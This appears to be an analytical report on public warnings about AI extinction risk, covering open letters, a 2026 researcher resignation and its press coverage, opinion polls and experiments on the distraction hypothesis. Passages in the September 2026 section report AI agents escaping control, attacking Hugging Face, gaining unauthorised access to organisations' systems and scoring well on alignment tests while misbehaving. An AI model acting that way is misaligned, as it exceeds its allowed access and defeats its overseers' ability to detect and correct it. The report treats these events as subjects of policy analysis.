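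In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another short text, the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. This was a much bigger demand than a six-month pause, yet the signatories were more varied. They included Hinton, Bengio, former Trump chief strategist Steve Bannon, former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The statement had more than 800 signatures at first and later more than 100,000.

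The wording of the statement helps explain who signed it. Few signatories would lose anything under a ban on a product that did not yet exist, but the heads of the leading AI companies would, and they did not sign. The statement's introduction lists several worries, from lost jobs and dignity to national security and extinction, so people could sign without sharing all of them. Paolo Benanti, the Vatican's adviser, signed as an individual and did not commit the Church.

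### Coalitions, employees and scientists

Organisers recruited groups as well as individuals for the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. Its website (*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026) describes its aim as keeping humans in charge of AI, and displays the logos of 42 organisations. Three are religious: the Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association and the Blessed Mother Family Foundation. Johnnie Moore, one of the two pastors who wrote to Trump about uncontrollable machines in 2025, leads the Congress of Christian Leaders. Neither the Vatican nor any Protestant denomination is among the 42.

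The other organisations include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. A union worried about jobs and a family group worried about children can both agree that humans should stay in charge, even if neither thinks much about extinction. But this aim is so broad that almost any law could be said to serve it.

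One of two later letters from narrower groups came in July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports more than 1,100 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. CNN's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports nearly 1,400.

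On 13 October about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, signed a letter on containment, which means keeping an AI system inside the limits its developers set. Constantin reports that the letter proposed a global organisation to write containment rules for models capable of hacking and to log any failures. Of the requests, this is the easiest to turn into specific duties for an official, but it is too technical to attract a teachers' union.

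| Text | Who signed | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (March 2023) | More than 1,000 people at first, later over 30,000 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| Extinction statement (May 2023) | More than 350 at first, mostly AI researchers and executives | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority |
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | More than 800 at first, later over 100,000, from both left and right | Ban superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it |
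| Pro-Human AI Declaration (March 2026) | Unions, campaign groups and three religious organisations, among others | Keep humans in charge of AI |
| Employees' letter (July 2026) | More than 1,100 staff of AI companies | Support tools for pacing development |
| Containment letter (October 2026) | About 400 scientists | Create an international body to set standards and record failures |

The totals are not comparable, because signing an online petition takes a minute, while a company's employee may have to explain the signature to a manager. Endorsements by organisations differ too, since a teachers' union, for example, can lobby legislators and campaign at elections, but its members may not all agree with its leaders about AI.

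### Interviews and lectures

Speakers have less control over an interview than over a letter, because a journalist chooses the questions and an editor chooses the headline. Even in a lecture, people may most remember an improvised line. Musk, for example, made his demon remark in 2014 while answering a question from the audience at MIT.

Hinton signed the containment letter on the same day in October 2026 that the *Guardian* published the interview in which he said "we're creating alien beings". Constantin's article for the website The Next Web covers both, but it puts the alien beings remark in its headline and opening quotation. The scientists' request, which would have been more useful to a legislator, comes later.

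Interviews also create disputes, which are easy to report. In September, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong. Hinton replied in the *Guardian* that he was pointing to a serious risk rather than predicting anything specific. He said people would not get on a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing.

### Resignations

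People who resign usually give something up, which makes a resignation more newsworthy than a signature. A resignation also gives a reporter a person, a date and a former employer to ask for comment. But most safety resignations before September 2026 attracted modest attention. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which drew roughly a million views in 48 hours.

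Jacob Coxon's resignation post got more than 150 million views within two days (Forlini, 2026, in *Fortune*). He was 27, had been at Anthropic for four months and was far less senior than Leike or Hinton. Lichtenberg observes that people with stronger credentials had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023.

### September 2026, day by day

The story began before Coxon resigned, when OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Hajdari (2026) reports in *'A gamble with our lives'* that OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot", and that Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

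Politicians responded directly to these incidents. On 10 August, Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) quoted a letter in which Sanders asked Altman, Amodei and Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, to pause AI development. He mentioned the Hugging Face attack and a similar incident involving a Meta model, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development*.

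On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. On the same day, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all".

On **Tuesday 8 September**, Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could kill everyone before the end of the decade, and that many executives softened this in public while expressing fear in private. The thread's main image is gambling, with no aliens or demons. Coxon addressed his closing appeal to researchers at AI companies rather than to politicians. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure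 to race but, as Stanciuc points out, did not call it fake.

In addition to the thread, he had given an interview to Amrith Ramkumar of the *Wall Street Journal*, so the newspaper had its own story at about the same time.

That evening his more senior colleague Evan Hubinger posted the reply that put the chance of extinction at more than 10%. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed him. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

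The replies seem to have mattered a great deal. CNN reported that Coxon's post gained attention after Hubinger's comment, and Axios judged in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that the comment made the warning "vastly more explosive". Without it, Anthropic could have dismissed Coxon as a junior employee who had only just joined.

Press coverage lost some of Hubinger's meaning. CNN reported that he put the chance at *under* 10%, the opposite of what he had written. Hubinger soon added that, according to Anthropic's own risk report, present AI systems had little chance of gaining such power. CNN mentioned this follow-up, but Rozen, reporting for Reuters, and Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted his first post without it. The follow-up changed the meaning considerably because it distinguished the systems people were using that week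 from those the companies hoped to build.

On Wednesday 9 September, Coxon said he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. He argued that this left him with nothing to gain from raising its value. He still had shares in OpenAI, but a ban on improving AI models would be unlikely to make those more valuable.

The view count rose quickly. PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) reported that evening that it was above 70 million, while Axios gave figures of 110 and 115 million the same day. The Associated Press reported, in an article that Fortune carried, that the posts had reached more than 100 million *people* overnight. Nobody has shown that they reached that many people, since X counts views and one person can account for several. A view also means only that the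 post appeared on a screen, so the figure is good evidence of unusual reach but weak evidence of how many people read the post or believed it.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to OpenAI with questions about its agents. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, called for a special session on AI. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the AI policy window was "open, for now" and that the company intended to use it (quoted in Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

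By Thursday 10 September, Coxon's warning had moved from X to television and talk shows. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns*, he said that the development of AI "doesn't look that different from" *Terminator* or other science fiction films. The story had not involved killer robots at first. He also gave an interview on Megyn Kelly's show, covered in *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026).

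Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". He was already working on a bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Gold's sources thought this was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. But Cruz said it was about biological and nuclear threats, while Coxon had mainly warned about companies losing control of their own systems.

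In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models.

On Friday 11 September, Solender reported that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Their proposals had little in common. Ted Lieu wanted every AI system to have an off switch that a human could use, Ruben Gallego wanted a special committee, and Sanders was still promising his ban. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had co-sponsored Lieu's bill, stressed that "we need AI to flourish".

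This variety partly results from how Coxon delivered his warning. In Entman's terms, he defined a problem, named a cause and passed a moral judgement, but barely recommended a remedy. He had suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models, so Forlini's complaint that he failed to say what anyone should do is slightly unfair. But he had not asked Congress for anything specific, so members could attach the warning to whatever bill they already had.

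The Republican leaders of the House showed no sign of urgency. The House had only four working days left before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of that time on a data centre bill. A senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The same lawmaker thought extreme predictions usually damaged the credibility of those who make them, but supported a special committee on AI because it would save other members' staff from having to learn the subject.

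Coxon appeared on one of the main Sunday political programmes on 13 September, according to ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026). Two days later, NPR covered the claim rather than Coxon, asking whether and how AI could wipe out humanity (Brumfiel, 2026, *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*).

Sanders had arranged for Hinton, Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra to brief senators privately for an hour on 16 September, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. On 17 September, OpenAI's disclosure of six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models gave PBS News a new reason to interview Coxon for *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026).

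The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor that keeps a database of AI incidents. Its entry *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) lists the resignation as an incident or hazard, although it involved no action by an AI system.

### What did the incident add, and what did Coxon add?

Three episodes in 2026 allow a rough comparison. Few people outside the industry noticed when Sharma resigned in February, before the summer's break-ins. By July there had been a break-in, and more than 1,100 insiders signed a letter, but the political response was still limited. September's warning followed a series of recent incidents and came from a man who had given up his job and shares, and a senior colleague agreed with him. Rozen found that the reaction in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings from staff and included lawmakers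 who seldom said much about AI.

The incidents gave lawmakers something they could investigate. Several lawmakers had questioned OpenAI about its agents in the weeks before Coxon resigned, and Hawley's letter the day after the resignation was about the Hugging Face attack rather than Coxon's claims. Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on his bill "for quite a while". Coxon therefore started neither the inquiries nor the main bill. He gave many more politicians a reason to speak in the same week, and he added a claim about human extinction that the incidents alone did not support.

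On 5 October, the New York City Council held its first hearing before all 51 members since 2022, to consider a package of AI bills. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Coxon told members humanity would probably lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who testified under subpoena, used the Hugging Face attack as evidence. He said the agents had "reasonable-looking scores" on tests of their alignment, and that OpenAI took days to find out what they had done. The attack supports his claim that companies may not notice when their safety work has failed. It is weaker evidence for Coxon's forecast, because OpenAI did find out and nobody died.

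The three episodes are only roughly comparable, because public opinion had also changed. Lichtenberg points out that Americans had turned against the data centres that AI companies need in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. People already angry about an AI company's effect on their electricity bills may be more willing to believe that the company is reckless in other ways.

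Lichtenberg also suggests that Coxon's post set off what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an *availability cascade*. People find a claim more plausible when they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, which makes it more plausible to others. Early chance events, such as who shares a post first, can determine which of several similar warnings takes off. A cascade can spread false claims as easily as true ones, so 150 million views are no evidence that Coxon was more accurate than Sharma.

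### Whose voices are in the news?

Coverage in September 2026 was unusual. Content analysis, in which researchers sort many articles by topic, source or tone, gives a better idea of ordinary coverage.

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos examined news from 27 countries and sorted the risks it mentioned into six categories. Risks to society were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, harmful content, and effects on how people think. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. Readers who remember headlines about extinction may therefore overestimate how much coverage it received, at least before 2026. The ranking varied with the outlets' political leanings.

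*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, looks more closely at six countries: the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Priorities differed by country. Within the United States, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets emphasised different risks and often described them in politicised language, so even Americans who read about AI every day could end up worried about different things.

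Industry has long had a large share of AI coverage. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, examined 760 articles that six British outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and about 12% of the articles mentioned Musk. Right-leaning outlets focused more on economics and international competition, and left-leaning ones more on discrimination and privacy. The study is old and covers only one country, but it shows that journalists relied on the industry to explain AI years before ChatGPT.

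They did so again in September 2026, but this time the insiders were criticising their own companies. Two Axios editors admitted that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise" but thought it would be reckless not to take them seriously, since the people giving them had seen models that the public had not. People with access to unreleased models can better describe what those models can do, but Ball's doubt about treating developers as experts on extinction still applies to Hubinger's number, which was the most widely repeated part of his reply.

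Axios explains that researchers may use a 10% chance of doom as shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented, while the public hears it as a safety warning. Hardly anyone would want to fly on Boeing's next generation of aircraft if the company's head of safety gave passengers the same odds.

Outlets with different political leanings covered Coxon's story. Within ten days he had spoken to the public broadcaster PBS, two of the big commercial networks and Kelly, who has a largely conservative audience. The response in Congress was less balanced, with Democrats leading the calls for new rules and a smaller number of Republicans joining them.

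## Do the warnings change what the public fears, and do they crowd out present harms?

By the end of September 2026, nearly three-quarters of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Coxon and Hubinger may have frightened some of them, but many had been worried for years. Critics of such warnings worry that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Researchers call this the *distraction hypothesis*. Political scientists have tested part of it in large experiments, but most of the evidence on whether warnings make people more afraid comes from polls.

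### Polls before and after September 2026

The longest run of similar figures comes from a question about how concerned people are that AI will end the human race. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the pause letter appeared, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement came later that spring, but when YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question in November, 43% were concerned. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36% for a similar question at the end of 2024.

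Fear of extinction seems to have fallen during twenty months of prominent warnings. It might have fallen further without them, but they did not produce a lasting rise. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that worry about AI's risks in general had meanwhile risen in the few polls that repeated their questions.

By September 2026, fear of extinction had risen again, among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

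The two surveys were three years apart, so they don't show that Coxon caused the change. In that time AI became far more capable, OpenAI's agents escaped, and many Americans came to resent data centres. There were signs of a political gap before September. In an earlier YouGov survey about technology in general, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological research, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall worry about AI, so the gap may be recent or limited to extinction. If the gap lasts, future warnings will probably persuade fewer people. Guisinger and Saunders found that people resisted independent experts on subjects that already divided the parties.

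Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to a before-and-after test. Its pollsters asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, little changed from March, although the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation had happened in between. The question is only a rough guide to fear of extinction, since someone could become much more afraid of a catastrophe without expecting AI to make daily life worse.

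The figure of nearly three-quarters also comes from the September poll, which found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when people had to choose, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm. Only 33% were more worried about AI agents doing harm by themselves, which was Coxon's main worry, even though the poll came three weeks after his posts.

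Comparing polls that asked different questions can make the rise in public fear look larger. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 American adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). A week after Coxon resigned, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a figure ten points higher. But The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll from the same week in which about two-thirds of people saw at least a *moderate risk*, which someone can see without thinking that AI is likely to destroy humanity.

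| Date | What pollsters asked Americans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race? | 46% |
| November 2023 | The same question | 43% |
| Late 2024 | A similar question | 36% |
| October 2025 | Is AI likely to destroy humanity? | 53% |
| Mid-September 2026 | Is there a risk that AI could destroy humanity? | About two-thirds, at least a moderate risk |
| Late September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% |

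The wording of survey questions affects the answers in other ways too. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 47.9% of Americans agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but 57.2% agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI. In another American survey, which specified time frames, only 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty.

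People also say that many other things are likely to wipe out humanity. In a YouGov survey on nine possible causes, 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to do it, 62% an act of God, 44% AI and 25% an alien invasion. These answers probably express how worried people feel rather than a considered forecast. In the same survey, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Using AI may therefore cause some of the fear, although worried people may also pay more attention to it.

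In a YouGov poll taken before the September warnings, 75% of adults in Britain were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in the week of the warnings.

### An hour at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, tried to measure how a warning affects the people who hear it, which polls cannot show. They did this at a book talk at Harvard on 11 March. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spent 13 minutes making his case. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that models trained on human writing may understand human values better. The audience asked questions for another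 13 minutes.

People answered the same anonymous questions before and after. The main question was how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89.

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. The average rose most, by 12 points, among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among those who had heard a great deal, the average rose by 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, though ten people are too few to support a conclusion about experts.

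The audience was unusual in starting with a median estimate of about 50%, whereas the median AI researcher in a large 2023 survey answered 5% to a similar question. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience already agreed with the extinction statement that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Afterwards 96% did, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. After hearing him explain why everyone may die, attendees may also have felt that they should appear worried. The study is good evidence that an hour of argument can sway people who choose to hear it, at least immediately afterward, but nobody knows whether they still felt that way a month later.

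People can also accept a warning and do nothing about it. *From catastrophic to concrete*, which the Centre for Future Generations wrote with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, reports a test of different messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to get people involved. The three organisations suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot see their own part in a story about extinction.

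They want the public to demand regulation, so they had a practical reason to find out which message works. Their result is hard to reconcile with the reaction to Coxon's post. But such a test measures the average response to a prepared message that is not accompanied by a resignation, and a post can spread widely without getting anyone to act.

### What people say AI is like

If talk of aliens and demons has changed how ordinary people think about AI, it should appear in the comparisons they make themselves. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like". They recruited about 1,000 people a month from an online panel between May 2023 and August 2024, with some gaps, and collected 11,790 usable answers. Software grouped similar answers, and the researchers sorted the groups by hand into 20 common metaphors.

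The most common answers were a tool and a brain, at about 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9%. An alien was not among the 20. The closest answers were an unexplored realm such as the ocean or outer space (2%) and a lifeform that might grow beyond human control (2%). Devils appeared only in a group of folklore characters that made up 1% of answers and also included fairy godmothers. Robots were more common, at 8%, and a few people mentioned the Terminator.

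Cheng and colleagues also measured how human each metaphor made AI sound by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it", so a teacher scores higher than a library. Human-sounding metaphors became 34% more common over the period. The score for warm and friendly wording rose by 41%, while perceived competence fell by 8%. More people compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and fewer to a computer.

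The finding is some evidence against the view that the warnings taught Americans to see AI as a hostile alien, since the study began in the same month as the extinction statement. But the question was about how AI works, which may have led people to think of a chatbot they had used rather than a future system they feared. The study also ended two years before the events of 2026.

Only 1% of the sample compared AI to a god, but this metaphor was among the best predictors of trust in AI and willingness to use it. The comparison also became more common over time. These results fit the Vatican's worry that people will treat AI as an idol better than they fit Musk's worry about demons.

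People who work with AI also disagree about what it is. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million tweets. They found recurring disputes over whether AI comes from rules that people design or emerges from sheer computing power, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow its development down or speed it up.

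According to Anthis and colleagues, professionals rely on such frames partly to cope with news that comes too fast, colleagues and relatives who understand AI differently, and the difficulty of saying who is responsible for AI's effects. The researchers infer that nuanced positions are difficult to promote because people fall back on a frame they already have. The interviewees were not typical members of the public, and the study was not designed to test whether a warning had changed anyone's mind. It does suggest why the alien comparison might appeal to someone who knows a lot about AI, since it gives a short answer to the question of whether AI is a tool or a mind.

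### Does it matter who gives the warning?

A good test would give people the same warning about AI and vary whether it came from a scientist, an executive or a priest. No such experiment seems to have been published.

Some polls have named the source of a warning without also asking the question with the source left out, so they can't show whether the source affected people's answers. In May 2026, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* reported that nearly six in ten people in Britain agreed with Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. A 2023 American poll told people that 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development, and found 69% support for one.

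The closest evidence on religious speakers is about climate change. In June 2015 Pope Francis published *Laudato si'*, an encyclical on the environment that accepted human responsibility for global warming. *Cross-Pressuring Conservative Catholics?* (Li et al., 2016) compared telephone surveys of about 2,750 Americans in total, taken shortly before and shortly after its release. Overall, people who had heard of the encyclical were no more concerned about the climate than people who had not, and the same was true among Catholics. But having heard of it was associated with more concern among liberals and less among conservatives. Conservative Catholics who knew of the encyclical also thought the pope less credible on climate change.

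These Catholics faced a conflict between their church and their political allies, and many seem to have resolved it by trusting the pope less. The survey cannot prove that the encyclical caused this, because people who follow the news closely are more likely to hear about an encyclical and also more likely to hold firm political views.

*Brief Exposure to Pope Francis Heightens Moral Beliefs About Climate Change* (Schuldt and colleagues, 2017) reports a more hopeful result. In this experiment, Americans who saw a photograph of Francis before giving their views were more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue, and the effect extended to Republicans. However, a photograph contains no argument for conservatives to reject, and regarding something as a moral issue does not necessarily mean supporting a law about it.

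This evidence applies only indirectly to AI. Americans had long argued about the climate along party lines before Francis wrote *Laudato si'*, but in 2023 liberals and conservatives were about equally worried that AI would end humanity. Leo XIV may therefore have had a more open audience for *Magnifica Humanitas* than Francis had for his encyclical. Leo's successors may not have that advantage if the gap that YouGov found in 2026 widens.

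### The case that extinction is a distraction

The distraction hypothesis is older than ChatGPT. By 2022, experts quoted in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* were saying that vivid stories about superintelligence might not be about the greatest risks. The hypothesis became much more prominent in 2023, after the pause letter and the extinction statement.

Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, called warnings of existential risk a diversion by the same people who had invested heavily in AI companies. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in *Scientific American* that wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography were dangers of products already on sale. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, said that "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost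 story" was hijacking attention from the problem regulators needed to solve. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, thought that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones would redirect money and legislators' attention.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that framing AI as an existential threat suits wealthy people in the global North, who overlook harm already happening elsewhere, such as misinformation campaigns in Kenya.

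These critics can accept that extinction is possible. Their argument depends on two other claims, that attention is limited and that extinction draws it away from AI's present harms rather than from unrelated subjects. Attention is obviously limited, but the second claim is less certain, because a person who reads about extinction might otherwise have read about football, and might go on to read about biased software.

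*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more elaborate version of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In this version, it distracts because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

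Swoboda and colleagues reject the argument. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than fear of extinction, and that extra money could pay for work on both kinds of risk. They add that academics and campaigners signed the extinction statement alongside the executives. Risto Uuk, one of the seven co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer.

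Their objection about investment is sound, but it doesn't address the most important effect. A critic could drop the claims about hype and still argue, as Buolamwini did, that legislators have limited time. Some executives also used the distraction argument themselves, which weakens the claim that distraction is a corporate strategy. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, warned against letting speculation crowd out nearer problems, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, objected to talk of doomsday scenarios.

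### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, carried out the most direct test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. No one could take part twice, and each sample was balanced for gender and ideology.

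Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One read five headlines with short opening texts about catastrophic threats from AI, another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite all the texts from real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

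Participants then rated statements about AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they judged whether AI would cause or be capable of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this mixed two ideas, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third experiment used all three measures.

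People who read about extinction mostly did not rate the immediate harms lower than the control group did, which is evidence against the distraction hypothesis.

| Effect of reading existential headlines | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12, not significant |
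| Immediate harm is likely within ten years (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

"Not significant" here means that the result could easily be due to chance after correcting for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. They had registered 69 in advance, and with that many, a few will look true by luck.

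The headlines raised fear of catastrophe by 0.28 points, about 7% of the scale's range. That is a respectable effect for five headlines, although the evidence was weaker when people used a ten-point scale. In the first experiment, the headlines also made people think AI more capable of immediate harm, rather than distracting them from it.

Only the −0.42 in the second experiment supports the critics. People who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter slightly less, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not reappear in the third experiment, which had more participants and was partly an attempt to repeat the result.

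People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. In the University of Zurich's announcement, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people are "much more worried" about present risks. That slightly overstates the ratings. Biased software already exists, so anyone should rate it as more likely than extinction, and people thought the two kinds of risk would have about the same impact.

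The experiments also leave much of what the critics fear untested. Participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the public has had years of coverage. More importantly, the questionnaire reminded everyone about bias, misinformation and jobs. By contrast, McCombs and Shaw asked voters in 1968 an open question about what concerned them most. Someone who has heard only about extinction might never mention biased software unprompted, yet still rate it as serious when asked about it.

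Ordinary surveys give some reassurance that three years of warnings have not pushed aside concerns about present harms. In June 2026, when ONS, Britain's official statistics agency, asked about the negative effects of AI, 81% of adults mentioned the difficulty of telling whether news was fake and 77% the use of personal data without consent. In the American survey where 41% feared that a technology would end the human race, 84% worried about its effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy.

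Some critics no longer think the warnings distract from present harms. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the Zurich paper and said he had been wrong about this, though he had changed his mind more than a year before the paper came out.

### Searches, grants and laws in 2023

The distraction hypothesis is also about institutions, which are harder to experiment on. The best available evidence is what happened to the people working on present harms when warnings of extinction first became major news in 2023.

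In August 2023 the Ford Foundation increased its yearly funding for both Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and Gebru's institute. It gave the League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. It gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, after $1 million over three years in 2021. That November, ten American philanthropies said they would spend more than $200 million on AI's present harms.

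Public interest in present harms also persisted. Google searches for "AI ethics", "algorithmic bias" and copyright were higher after the spring of 2023 than in the months before it, though searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell. Several prominent critics, including Whittaker and Bender, gained Twitter followers faster than before.

None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. ChatGPT increased interest in AI topics generally, so searches for algorithmic bias might have risen even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. One attempt to separate the two influences statistically found that interest in extinction had close to zero effect on interest in most present harms. Copyright was the clearest exception, as interest in extinction appeared to reduce interest in it. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so some of the money may reflect decisions made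 before the warnings. The figures rule out a collapse in support for work on present harms, but not a modest loss.

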